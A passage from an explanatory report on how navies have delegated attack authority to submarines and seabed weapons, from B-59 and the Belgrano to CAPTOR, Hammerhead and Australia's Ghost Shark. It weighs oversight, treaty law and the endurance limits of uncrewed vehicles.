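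In both versions, Savitsky believed that war might have begun, wanted the nuclear torpedo ready, and changed his mind after Arkhipov and others talked to him. Neither version describes anyone arming the weapon or aiming it at a ship, so B-59 was at least several steps from firing. This evidence doesn't support the popular story that three officers had to vote and only Arkhipov refused. Orlov describes a consultation but mentions no rule that required one.

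Arkhipov's presence on board was also partly luck. The brigade was moving to a new base and had spread its staff officers among the four boats, so B-59 had a second senior officer who, by Drent's account, shared command with the captain.

A similar danger arose with B-130, another of the Foxtrots. While the destroyer USS Blandy was hunting it, Blandy's sonar operators mistook the submarine's decoys for torpedoes, and the destroyer's captain prepared to fire. As B-130 surfaced, an over-eager American sailor trained a gun on it, and the Soviet captain prepared torpedoes in turn. Drent's source is a book by a former Blandy officer that contains much imagined dialogue, so the details may be embellished. Still, *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) draws on eyewitness interviews and concludes that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders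 to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

### The order to sink the Belgrano

The British submarine HMS Conqueror had far better communications in May 1982, during the Falklands War. It was nuclear-powered but carried no nuclear weapons. Conqueror was following the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, which was outside the exclusion zone Britain had declared around the islands. The rules of engagement did not allow Conqueror's captain, Christopher Wreford-Brown, to attack the cruiser there.

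Early on 2 May Admiral Sandy Woodward, the British task force commander, believed that Argentina was closing on his ships from two sides, with an aircraft carrier to the north and the cruiser Belgrano to the south. British submarines had lost track of the carrier but were still tracking the cruiser. Woodward asked London to change the rules of engagement, he explained in a lecture quoted by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. He could not change them himself because the fleet headquarters at Northwood, outside London, controlled the submarines. By his later account, he sent Conqueror an order to attack anyway, to force a quick decision, and Northwood stopped it.

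Ministers agreed to the change. Northwood sent the new rules at 1.30 pm London time, according to Margaret Thatcher's memoirs, excerpted in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Decision to sink the Belgrano*. A minister later told Parliament that the signal first reached the submarine, slightly garbled, some time after 3 pm, and that Conqueror did not report that it had received and understood the order until after 5 pm (Hansard, 1985). Northwood had meanwhile rebroadcast the order, but the government later said it could not establish how many times. Conqueror torpedoed the cruiser just before 8 pm, killing 323 Argentine sailors.

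The new permission left headquarters at least three and a half hours before the captain could confirm it, on a day when communications were relatively good. He did not act on the garbled version. Because Conqueror had replied, London had almost three hours in which it could have tried to call off the attack. A hidden uncrewed submarine that could only receive messages would not have given headquarters that notice.

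Wreford-Brown's part is less clear. The government told Parliament in 1984 that he did not ask for the change of rules. The Guardian reported that he said London confirmed the orders during the afternoon and repeated them twice. The newspaper took this to mean that London had confirmed them after he reported the Belgrano's change of course, even if he had not questioned them. The cruiser had turned away from the islands that morning, and critics of the government argued for years over whether it was still a threat.

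Two days later London narrowed the permission. When Conqueror signalled early on 4 May that it meant to return to the area of the sinking, headquarters ordered it not to attack warships rescuing survivors. Their rescue work had made them improper targets, though their types and nationality were the same as before.

Other British permissions in that war were much more mechanical. An amended signal of April 1982, listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*, let British submarines presume that any submarine "not classified nuclear" was Argentine and attack it. A computer could apply that test, which worked because Argentina had only diesel submarines and Britain had sent only nuclear-powered ones. Britain later sent a diesel submarine, HMS Onyx, which the same wording would have made a target.

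### Letters of last resort

Britain's ballistic-missile submarines operate under much tighter control, though it may become very loose if the government is destroyed. Only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons, as the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* states. To keep an enemy from escaping retaliation by destroying the government first, each new Prime Minister writes a letter to the captain of each of the four submarines, with instructions for that case. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) described the practice when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026.

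A captain who loses radio contact must follow set steps before opening the Prime Minister's letter. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024) quotes a declassified briefing from the 1980s that describes them. If there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours, the captain was to open a first envelope. It held the fleet commander's instructions on when to open a second envelope, which contained the Prime Minister's instructions. Captains reportedly also check, over several days, whether BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme is still on the air (Arms Control Wonk, 2007).

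Nobody outside the process knows what the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders contain. Newspapers have reported four options: retaliate, place the submarine under American command, go to Australia, or use your own judgement. The Ministry of Defence told a journalist in July 2026 that it held no record of any such list, and earlier replies suggest that the government does not keep old letters (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). British leaders have disagreed about whether to retaliate. The American Prospect's *Human Button* (2008) reports that former defence secretary Denis Healey said he would not have ordered retaliation even after a Soviet attack had destroyed the country, while former Prime Minister James Callaghan said he would have.

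The first three options leave the captain to judge whether the conditions hold. The fourth, if any Prime Minister has ever chosen it, lets one officer decide whether to kill millions of people. No government has publicly given a conventional uncrewed weapon comparable authority.

The same 1980s briefing contains a good argument against delegating. The commander of Britain's bombers had standing authority to retaliate on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any politician. The fleet commander had no such authority. Bombers had to take off to survive and would soon run out of fuel, so somebody had to decide quickly, whereas a hidden submarine could wait for surviving ministers to take control. Concealment and endurance were therefore reasons to give the fleet commander less authority, although people usually cite them as reasons to give uncrewed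 submarines more. The comparison is imperfect because a landing ship, unlike a city, can move out of reach while the submarine waits.

### Locks on the missiles

The letters work only if the crew can launch without outside help. Gower, a retired rear admiral who once oversaw nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that British missiles have no permissive action links, the coded locks that keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the code. Each submarine therefore sails with everything it needs to launch. When a peer asked about such locks in 1995, the government declined to discuss the arrangements in detail.

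American submarines had no external lock either for most of the Cold War, although the United States began fitting them to many other nuclear weapons in the 1960s. One reason is that a submarine launch takes the cooperation of far more people than a Minuteman launch. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* says that the Air Force cut its missile launch crews from four people to two when it introduced the Minuteman, and decided that the two should need an outside input before they could launch. The Navy also worried that a lock could stop a legitimate launch if the code failed to arrive.

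In 1992 a US government commission on nuclear safety recommended a device that would require a message from outside the submarine before the crew could launch, and the Navy had the system fully in place by 1 October 1997. According to public accounts, the launch message now contains the combination to an onboard safe, which holds a key the crew needs to fire.

Britain and the United States use very similar missiles but have made opposite choices about whether a submarine captain can launch them on his or her own. Britain accepts some risk of an unauthorised launch so that a submarine can retaliate after the government has been destroyed. The United States, with more submarines, more launch sites and more ways to get a message out, decided it could remove its captains' ability to launch on their own. It did so even though more than 30 years of patrols had passed without an unauthorised launch.

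An external lock would be easy to fit to a conventional uncrewed submarine, since the code can travel on the one-way broadcasts that reach submerged boats. The vehicle could search, follow and aim, but could not fire until it received the code from headquarters. The drawback, which worried the US Navy, is that the code may not arrive in time.

According to Gower, officials would advise a Prime Minister with any doubts to withhold a launch order until the last safe moment, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled and a message cancelling the launch may not reach the submarine in time. Officers who load an attack permission into an uncrewed submarine before it leaves port instead give the order at the earliest moment, when they have the least information.

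### How well the argument carries over to machines

Crewed submarines provide a partial precedent for uncrewed ones. For years at a time, states have let commanders they could not reach choose targets by class and area, and have tolerated terrible mistakes that resulted. Anyone who objects to uncrewed submarines only because nobody ashore approves each attack would also have to object to most submarine warfare since 1914.

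A captain's judgement includes several abilities, and software can replace some more easily than others. Rejecting a garbled order is easy to automate, because software can check a message for errors and verify its sender's code more reliably than a tired radio operator can. It is harder to replace the captain's ability to doubt a clear order, which depends on noticing that the situation no longer fits what headquarters had in mind.

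A captain out of contact draws on information nobody planned to provide. The Foxtrot crews followed the crisis through American commercial radio, and according to Ketov, Arkhipov recognised a signal that Savitsky took for an attack. Engineers could give an uncrewed vehicle a radio receiver and a language model to interpret the news. They would then have to decide how much weight to give a news report against an explicit permission, and an enemy could exploit that rule by broadcasting false reports.

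Consultation between officers is also hard to reproduce on an uncrewed submarine. Arkhipov was useful because he had the standing to contradict the captain and saw the scene from a different place. On British missile submarines, two officers other than the captain authenticate a launch order. A navy could require two classifiers to agree, but they would tend to make the same mistakes if trained on the same recordings.

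A captain may also take more care because superiors, courts or newspapers may ask questions later, but the historical record is not reassuring. On 3 September 1939, the first day of Britain's war with Germany, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the passenger liner Athenia and killed more than a hundred people. Its captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, had orders to spare such ships and said he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser. The German navy hid the sinking, had the submarine's log falsified and never court-martialled him. A machine cannot feel shame or go to prison, but the officers who wrote its permission to act can, if the navy keeps honest records of what they wrote.

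The best argument for the machine comes from B-59. Heat, bad air, exhaustion and anger drove Savitsky to the point of readying a nuclear weapon, and none of those would affect a computer in the same way. Savitsky also had no permission to fire under the three cases Ketov remembered, since nobody had holed the hull and Moscow had sent no order. A machine that followed those instructions literally would not have fired the torpedo. But if a practice charge had gone off too close and cracked the hull, the same machine would have started a nuclear exchange, with nobody on the conning tower to see that the Americans were only signalling.

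A navy can also give a machine less permission than it could reasonably give a crew. According to Arkhipov, the Soviet captains' written orders allowed them to use conventional weapons if someone attacked the submarine, so their permission to fire depended on whether they read the American fire as an attack. Few navies would deny a crew the right to defend itself. An uncrewed submarine has nobody aboard to protect, so a navy can forbid it to fire in self-defence and accept the loss of the vehicle. That rule would have removed the most dangerous ambiguity in the Atlantic in 1962. A navy can also limit the machine to attacking one type of warship, within a few square miles and over three days, and forbid any attack near other vessels. These limits are far tighter than any the American captains received in 1941.

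A narrowly worded permission helps less when it omits the important fact. A vehicle permitted to attack Argentine destroyers within a given area on 4 May 1982 would have met destroyers that matched the type, place and date but were searching for survivors. London added an exception for rescue because a captain had said where he was going. The vehicle's programmers could have added one too, but the vehicle would then have needed to recognise a rescue, mostly from the sound of slow-moving ships, and ships hunting submarines also sound like that.

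Uncrewed vehicles would also be more likely to share the same error. The four Foxtrot captains faced similar pressure but responded differently, so if one panicked, he endangered only his own boat. If a navy loads the same software and the same permission into 20 vehicles, all of them may misclassify the same sound, and an enemy who discovers the flaw in one can use it against the rest.

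## The CAPTOR mine and other armed systems left on the seabed

Long before the US Navy had large uncrewed submarines, it had a mine that could attack submarines without further human approval. The Mk 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was in service from 1979 to 2001. Goodyear Aerospace built each mine around a Mk 46, a lightweight homing torpedo that American aircraft and warships also carried.

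An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine in deep water. On the way down its container paid out an anchor, then floated upright at a preset depth, according to Military Periscope, a defence database. It could wait there for weeks or months. Its passive sonar picked up sounds, and a small computer compared them with a library of acoustic signatures. When a sound matched a submarine's, the container released the torpedo without human approval. The torpedo then searched in a circle or a snaking line until it found a target to chase.

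The VP-4 Association, a group linked to an American patrol squadron, says that the computer could tell ships from submarines and that the torpedo attacked only submerged targets. The limit on the torpedo is the better safeguard, because a torpedo that stays well below the surface can't hit a freighter even if the computer mistakes the ship for a submarine.

The torpedo could reach about 7.3 kilometres, so one mine covered roughly 167 square kilometres. Planners wanted CAPTOR partly for a barrier across the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which Soviet submarines from the Arctic had to cross to reach the Atlantic. The strait between Greenland and Iceland is about 290 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so in theory a line of 20 mines could have covered it. Even at the highest published price, $377,000 each, the line would have cost about $7.5 million, far less than one submarine.

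A real barrier would have needed many more mines. Each mine held one torpedo, so every shot left a gap almost 15 kilometres wide. The 44-kilogram warhead was about a seventh the size of a heavyweight torpedo's, so its effectiveness against the largest Soviet submarines was doubtful. Public accounts differ on whether CAPTOR could tell a hostile submarine from a friendly one, or only a submarine from a ship. The Navy could protect its own submarines by keeping them out of the area, but it couldn't control where neutral countries' submarines went. CAPTOR was never used in combat, so nobody knows how well its classifier would have worked in noisy, crowded wartime waters.

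### A mine or an autonomous weapon

CAPTOR belongs on the rung of the ladder of delegation where a machine chooses a target within a set class and area. Its authority could last for months but was otherwise narrow, because the mine stayed in one place, attacked only submarines, and could only release its torpedo or hold it.

In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) class the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War as a weapon with a human in the loop, because a submariner found a ship and fired at it. After launch, the Wren ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. CAPTOR's torpedo homed in much the same way, but its capsule detected the target and launched the torpedo without a submariner.

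They have a separate category for weapons that attack general classes of target over a broad area without anyone knowing which targets they will hit. Their examples include an American anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile from the 1980s and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars. CAPTOR entered service before either, so if it belongs in the same category, lethal autonomy did arrive under water first, though only by a few years.

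Scharre and Horowitz also warn that any definition of "autonomous weapon" that covers many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because it misses what people fear about future ones. This is a good reason not to count every contact mine, but a weaker reason to leave out CAPTOR, since few weapons have ever identified a type of target by its sound and launched another weapon to chase it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons nevertheless exempts mines.

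A better reason to treat a mine as different in kind from a vehicle that moves and replans is that the officers who lay a mine choose its location. They can study which vessels pass there and when, and they can warn others away. Engineers can also test nearly everything the mine might do, because it has one decision to make and makes it the same way each time. A vehicle's decisions depend on where it has been and what it has met, so the number of situations to test grows with every day at sea.

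Movement also makes the area a weapon can threaten much larger. If the uncrewed submarine in the strait carried CAPTOR's torpedo and could detect targets out to the torpedo's full range, it could threaten about 13,000 square kilometres over ten days at 2 knots without crossing its own path. That is nearly 80 times the area of the mine's circle.

A navy could remove much of this difference by ordering the vehicle to stay within a circle as small as the mine's. But an anchor physically holds the mine in place, while the vehicle would have to rely on its own estimate of its position to stay inside the circle. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, and errors in dead reckoning build up between fixes, so a vehicle could leave its permitted area while its computer still calculated that it was inside.

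Some weapons already move into position and then wait for a target. The Mk 67 Submarine Launched Mobile Mine, which the United States has had since 1987, is a converted torpedo that travels from a submarine to a shallow spot and lies there as a mine. It cannot search for targets on the way, so officers still choose where it attacks.

CAPTOR is therefore a precedent for letting a machine decide to kill a submarine's crew, but a poor one for mission-level autonomy. It is also politically untested, because although the Navy bought the mines and planned to use them, no government ever had to explain why one had sunk the wrong submarine.

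### A treaty written for contact mines

The main treaty on sea mines, the *Convention (VIII) relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague VIII, is much older than any of these weapons. Both sides in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 laid large numbers of mines that exploded when a ship touched them, and the danger to merchant shipping prompted governments to negotiate the treaty, as Nasu and Letts (2020) explain in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*.

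Hague VIII doesn't ban mines. It sets rules for what happens when people lose control of them:

- An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. This is the rule for mines that drift from the start.
- An anchored contact mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

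The treaty also requires a state that uses anchored mines to take "every possible precaution" for the safety of peaceful shipping. The state must do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited time. If the minefield is no longer watched, the state must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs allow. When the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

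These rules cover CAPTOR only in part. The capsule responds to sound rather than contact, so on a strict reading the rules on contact mines do not apply to it. The rule on torpedoes does apply to the torpedo inside, which must become harmless if it misses. The treaty therefore regulates the last few minutes of an attack but not the months of waiting or the decision to fire.

Another weakness of the treaty is that it applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it. Russia never signed, so Hague VIII would not formally have bound the United States in the war for which it built CAPTOR. An article in a US Naval War College journal, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concludes that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has still shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice.

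The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, dropped the limitation to contact mines. It requires mines to neutralise themselves if they come loose or if control over them is "otherwise lost". The manual isn't a treaty, and the phrase is hard to apply to a weapon designed to operate without communication. A navy could argue that it controls such a mine through the settings it chose, as long as the mine stays in place and operates according to them. On that view, the navy would lose control if the mooring broke, but not if a ceasefire order didn't reach the mine.

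If a navy treated an armed uncrewed submarine as an unanchored mine, the one-hour rule would require it to make the vehicle harmless an hour after losing contact, which would end most patrols on the first day. Nasu and Letts point out that a machine that can both navigate and blow itself up does not fit neatly into the existing categories. A vehicle that fires torpedoes and returns to base is even less like the drifting mines of 1907.

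### From unarmed pods to Hammerhead

In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began two projects to leave equipment in the sea until the Navy needed it. DARPA described neither as a weapon, though people often mention them alongside armed seabed systems.

DARPA's *Hydra* would have placed standard containers in shallow international waters for weeks or months. Ships, submarines or aircraft would have delivered the containers, which would have held surveillance equipment, gear to counter enemy mines, or drones. Operators would have controlled them from over the horizon. The programme is complete, but the Navy has announced no operational system that came directly from it.

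DARPA's *Upward Falling Payloads* had the more ambitious aim of leaving pods on the deep ocean floor for years. Each pod would have a "riser" to protect its load from the pressure and carry it to the surface, and a communications system to trigger the launch. More than ten teams studied the idea. In the second phase, contractors built risers and communications equipment, tested them at sea, and worked on three payloads: two aerial drones of different sizes and a lighter-than-air kite that would tow a device through the water. DARPA planned to demonstrate the complete system at sea in a third phase. There is no public sign that the Navy put it into service.

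AFCEA's *Falling Up From the Ocean Floor* describes pods that were meant to stay asleep until a person called them, possibly from hundreds of miles away. CAPTOR, by contrast, was ready to fire until its authorization expired or its battery ran out. If communication fails, a sleeping pod is useless, but an active mine is still dangerous. A navy could put a torpedo in a sleeping pod, and the human order to wake it would then come much closer in time to the attack than with CAPTOR.

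CAPTOR's successor is Hammerhead, a moored capsule that holds the newer Mk 54 torpedo. Its onboard computer determines whether a contact is hostile before the mine fires, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026). The magazine also lists a communications module that can receive updates or send the mine's status, which would be a large change from CAPTOR.

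| System | Load | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTOR | Homing torpedo | In American service from 1979 to 2001 |
| Quickstrike mines | Explosive charge | In American service since 1983 |
| Submarine Launched Mobile Mine | Explosive charge | In American service since 1987 |
| Hydra | Sensors, drones and mine-clearing gear | Research project, now complete |
| Upward Falling Payloads | Aerial drones and a kite | Contractors tested parts at sea |
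| Clandestine Delivered Mine | Explosive charge | In development in May 2025, with money for production |
| Hammerhead | Homing torpedo | In development in May 2025, now on order in quantity |

The US Navy (2025) distinguishes mines in service from mines in development. Since then it has ordered many more Hammerheads. In September 2026, Naval Today's *US Navy orders additional Hammerhead anti-submarine mine systems* (2026) reported a $230 million order, with deliveries until late 2028. Reported awards to the manufacturer, General Dynamics, now total about $365 million, compared with about $276 million for the original contract with every option included.

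Overall American spending on mines has risen just as sharply. Procurement stayed below $11 million a year from 2014 to 2023, then reached $59 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Maritime Mines*, a summary of the defence budget. The Navy asked for $179 million for 2026, largely because American commanders in the Pacific wanted more Hammerheads. The fleet needs the extra mines from fiscal year 2027, according to a notice quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines*.

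This evidence doesn't prove that any Hammerhead is in the sea today. Military & Aerospace Electronics writes that ships and submarines already deploy the mine, but this may only describe how the Navy intends to lay it. The same article describes laying by underwater drone as a future possibility, while Naval Today, citing the Navy, says that drones can deploy it. Once they do, an uncrewed submarine could lay a mine already authorized to attack in waters too dangerous for a crewed minelayer, and leave before the mine attacked anything.

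Armed seabed systems outside the United States include Delian's Interceptigon and the PMK-2, a Russian torpedo mine. Navies have little reason to disclose whether or where they have placed such systems.

### How a mine learns that a war has ended

A mine stays dangerous until something inside it changes or somebody removes it. By contrast, the crew of U-2336, who sank two merchant ships in May 1945 after missing the order to stop, could at least learn of their mistake later.

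The simplest answer is a timer, which needs no message and gives an enemy no signal to imitate. In May 1972 American aircraft mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong and set the mines to become active after about three days, so that foreign ships could leave. When the US Navy swept the area in 1973 under the peace agreement, it set off only one mine, in large part because most of them had already destroyed themselves or gone inert on timers. But officers who set a timer have to guess how long the war will last. If they set a mine to disarm after six months and the fighting stops after five weeks, the mine stays armed for almost five more months.

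A remote command could end the danger sooner. The National Academies foresaw whole minefields that a navy could switch on and off from a distance. The US Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) set out plans to activate and deactivate the torpedo mine remotely and to change which targets it would attack. The Navy also planned to give the Clandestine Delivered Mine, a shallow-water weapon for large uncrewed submarines to lay, a fuze that could arm and disarm repeatedly, and it scheduled an in-water trial of the mine's remote control. Public documents don't establish which of these functions work on the mines the Navy is now buying.

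A deep moored mine is harder to communicate with than an uncrewed submarine, because it may float hundreds of metres down, far below the reach of VLF radio, and can't rise to receive a signal. Messages would have to reach it by sound or through an antenna near the surface.

The message is easier to send after a ceasefire, though, because the navy no longer has to hide its transmissions. It can broadcast as loudly as it likes and repeat a short coded order for days. The former enemy may even let a ship into its waters to send the order. The code still has to be hard to forge, because anyone who could forge it during the war could switch off the whole barrier.

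Knowing whether every mine has disarmed is the harder problem. If a navy lays 40 torpedo mines and each has a 95 per cent chance of disarming when ordered to, two will stay armed on average, and the chance that all 40 disarm is only about 13 per cent. If each mine also has a timer that fails one time in a hundred, and the two failures are unrelated, the expected number still armed after the timers expire drops to 0.02. A timer is therefore worth having even on a mine that can receive commands.

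Mines could acknowledge an order to disarm, but an enemy who copied or forged the order in wartime could then make them reveal their positions. A mine that stayed silent might have disarmed but have a broken transmitter, or it might never have received the order. Captains would have to treat the area as dangerous until the mines' timers ran out or somebody swept it.

A disarmed mine still contains explosive and torpedo fuel, so the duty to remove it remains. DARPA noted that recovering a pod from the deep ocean would probably cost far more than building and placing it, and saw this as an advantage because it would discourage an enemy from trying. After the war, the navy that laid the device would face the same cost.

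## Australia's Ghost Shark and the large vehicles of the United States and China

A moored mine makes one decision in one place, but a vehicle that carries mines across an ocean must also navigate, avoid other ships, cope with its own breakdowns and return home. Australia is buying dozens of vehicles for such voyages, all of them Ghost Sharks. The local branch of Anduril, an American defence company, builds them in Sydney. Anduril developed Ghost Shark from its commercial vehicle, Dive-XL. Ghost Shark fits in a shipping container, and the navy can launch it from a ship or a wharf.

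### From prototype to fleet

In May 2022 Anduril agreed with the Royal Australian Navy and the government's defence scientists to build three prototypes in three years. In the Australian Department of Defence's *National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program, Ghost Shark* (2024), the defence industry minister, Pat Conroy, said each side paid over A$70 million, or about A$140 million together. The department's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) puts the government's spending alone at A$140 million. Both figures could be right, because the later one includes payloads and production facilities, and the government had added money in the meantime. ASCA, the department's innovation agency, lists a further A$20.1 million in August 2024.

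Anduril delivered the first prototype in April 2024, a year early, and had delivered all three by September 2025. That month the government signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion for production, maintenance and further development. Ministers said only that the government would buy "dozens" of the vehicles.

Conroy had promised the first production vehicle by the end of 2025, but by the time of the contract the date had slipped to January 2026. Anduril displayed the vehicle when it opened its factory on 31 October 2025. Breaking Defense ran the headline *First Ghost Shark Extra Large AUV delivered to Australian navy*, but according to the article, the vehicle still had to pass its sea trials. The navy had received some Ghost Sharks by 15 April 2026, according to Army Recognition's *Australian Navy Fields Ghost Shark XL-AUV as New Maritime Autonomous Unit Enters*. It is unclear whether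 the first arrived in January.

The navy has also set up a unit to operate Ghost Shark alongside a smaller underwater drone, Speartooth, and a surface drone, Bluebottle. In October 2026 Conroy said that Ghost Sharks were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate". The number delivered and details of any patrols are secret.

On 19 October 2026 the Australian government unveiled three payloads for the Ghost Shark. Arthur (2026), in *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads*, reports that two were sea mines and a swarm of Altius-600 loitering munitions, small aircraft that can circle before diving on a target. The third was a container of supplies, according to Luck (2026), in *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*. None was a torpedo like the one Britain's Excalibur launched in September. Arthur writes that the navy is fielding these payloads, but the ministers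 referred to their "development and integration", which doesn't establish that armed Ghost Sharks are on patrol.

Mines and aerial drones would call for different kinds of delegation. If Ghost Shark lays mines, it can follow a programmed route to a set location, and each mine then determines which ship to attack. The aerial drones can use radio once they are in the air, so a person could choose their targets on a screen. The vehicle also comes to the surface or close to it to launch them. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video showing a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. The drones would be easier to keep under human control than the mines, even though a swarm looks more like the autonomous weapon people fear.

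### Who may authorise a strike

Australian officials have said much about Ghost Shark's ability to strike but almost nothing about who would authorise a strike. At the contract launch, Conroy called it "a lethal, autonomous capability". The defence minister, Richard Marles, said he would be "very coy indeed" about what the vehicles would do (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Sydney*, 2025). Anduril's Australian chief executive told Janes that the navy would determine the missions (Cowan, *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV*).

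At a press conference in August 2026, a reporter asked Admiral Mark Hammond, the chief of Australia's defence force, whether he would support an international ban on fully autonomous weapons (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). He said that was a decision for government. The reporter then asked whether Australia would inevitably follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop. Hammond replied that wars are a marathon and that Australia needs allies. The chief defence scientist, Tanya Monro, described AI in general as "a tool in the hands of the expert and the war fighter", but an operator cannot direct a vehicle during a week without contact.

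This secrecy is weak evidence that Australia plans to let the vehicles choose targets, because navies also keep the rules of engagement for crewed submarines secret, a comparison Marles made himself. But a government can say who holds an authority without revealing the rules for using it. Britain, for example, states that only the Prime Minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Bluebottle's manufacturer describes a human "on the loop", though its boat stays on the surface, where human supervision is much easier to arrange.

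Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, doubts that keeping a human in the loop is the answer. In *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*, he argues that this requires a reliable communications link, and that anyone who has one "might just as well use a remotely piloted system". The argument is good for aircraft but weaker for uncrewed submarines, because approving an attack takes one short exchange while remote piloting takes constant contact. A Ghost Shark could raise a mast once to request permission to attack and steer itself for the rest of a four-week patrol.

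Baker also points to automation bias, people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. The problem is worse under water, because the officer who gives permission may have very little other evidence.

### Speed, power and endurance

How long a large vehicle can stay out depends mostly on its speed and the power its electronics use. Water resistance rises with roughly the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with roughly the cube. A vehicle going twice as fast needs about eight times the power for its propeller.

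The sonar, computers and navigation equipment draw power at any speed. Engineers call this the hotel load. If the battery holds energy *E*, the hotel load is *H*, the speed is *v* and *k* is a constant for the hull and propeller, then:

Endurance = E / (H + k·v³)

Range = E·v / (H + k·v³)

A very slow vehicle uses most of its battery on electronics because the journey takes so long, while a fast one uses most of it on the propeller. Range is greatest at a speed in between, where a small change in speed barely affects it. If the onboard systems draw power H and propulsion draws k·v³ at speed v, setting the derivative of range with respect to speed to zero gives H + k·v³ = 3k·v³, so k·v³ = H/2. The vehicle therefore travels farthest when propulsion uses half as much power as the onboard systems.

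Suppose the battery holds 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the hotel load is 1 kilowatt, and propulsion takes 0.5 kilowatts at 3 knots.

| Speed | Propulsion | Total power | Endurance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | None | 1 kW | 42 days | None |
| 2 knots | 0.15 kW | 1.15 kW | 36 days | 1,740 nautical miles |
| 3 knots | 0.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 28 days | 2,000 nautical miles |
| 5 knots | 2.3 kW | 3.3 kW | 13 days | 1,510 nautical miles |
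| 8 knots | 9.5 kW | 10.5 kW | 4 days | 760 nautical miles |

These figures are illustrative, and Ghost Shark's real ones are secret, but they are plausible. Boeing gives a best speed of 2.5 to 3 knots and a maximum of 8 for its Echo Voyager, from which it developed the US Navy's Orca, according to *Use of Large Unmanned Vehicles in Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (Flakus, 2022), a paper by an American naval officer at the Naval War College. Anduril advertises a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles for Dive-XL.

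With this battery, the vehicle could not complete the 20-day patrol in the strait. Ten days of travel at 5 knots would use about 796 kilowatt-hours and ten days of circling at 2 knots another 276, for a total of 1,072. The vehicle would run out of power about 107 nautical miles short of port. If it travelled at 3 knots instead, it could spend 14 days in the strait and still return to port. But it would take more than eight days to reach the strait rather than five, so its orders would be three days older when it arrived.

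Onboard computing also uses energy. If a better computer added a steady 200 watts to the hotel load, the maximum range would fall from 2,000 to about 1,770 nautical miles. Engineers can avoid much of that loss by keeping the computer in sleep mode until the sonar detects something of interest, but a simpler program then has to determine what is of interest.

The formula also helps in judging advertised endurance. Defense Daily reports that Anduril designed Ghost Shark to stay at sea for months, but the imaginary vehicle would last only six weeks even if it never moved. To last for months, Ghost Shark would need a much larger battery, a lower hotel load, or long periods with most of its equipment off. All three are possible, but the last would prevent it from watching a strait continuously.

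### Orca and Dive-XL

The United States started earlier than Australia. Its navy ordered five Orca prototypes in fiscal year 2019 and later a sixth vehicle for testing and training. Each is about the size of a subway car. The navy wanted them partly to secretly lay Hammerhead, the torpedo mine that succeeds CAPTOR (Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2023)).

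That mission requires the vehicle to make fairly few decisions. Orca would travel to a position that officers had chosen, release the mines and leave. Even so, O'Connor reports GAO findings that the programme had fallen around five years behind schedule by July 2026. The delay shows how hard it is to build a large, dependable vehicle, even when people choose its targets.

Orca is also expensive. In 2023 the navy planned to buy one more in each of the fiscal years 2026, 2027 and 2028, for $113 million to $118 million each. If Australia's "dozens" means at least 24, each Ghost Shark costs at most A$71 million, or about US$47 million, including maintenance and development. The comparison is rough because the vehicles differ in size and the budgets count different things. But the lower price would let Australia risk its vehicles more freely.

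The American military has also turned to Anduril. In April 2025 the Pentagon asked companies for a large vehicle that could navigate without GPS, dive below 200 metres and place payloads on the seabed. *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that it chose Dive-XL in March 2026, after what Anduril calls the longest demonstration by any vehicle of this class. Anduril was due to conduct another long demonstration within four months of receiving the contract. A long voyage provides good evidence about a vehicle's batteries and navigation but little about whether it could choose a target.

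Echo Voyager and Dive-XL may differ in how often people can reach them. Echo Voyager recharges its batteries with a diesel generator, which needs air, so on a long voyage it has to come up every few days and can receive new orders then. Dive-XL is all-electric and does not need to surface. Anduril presents this as an advantage, and it does help the vehicle stay hidden, but it also removes a regular chance for people to change the plan.

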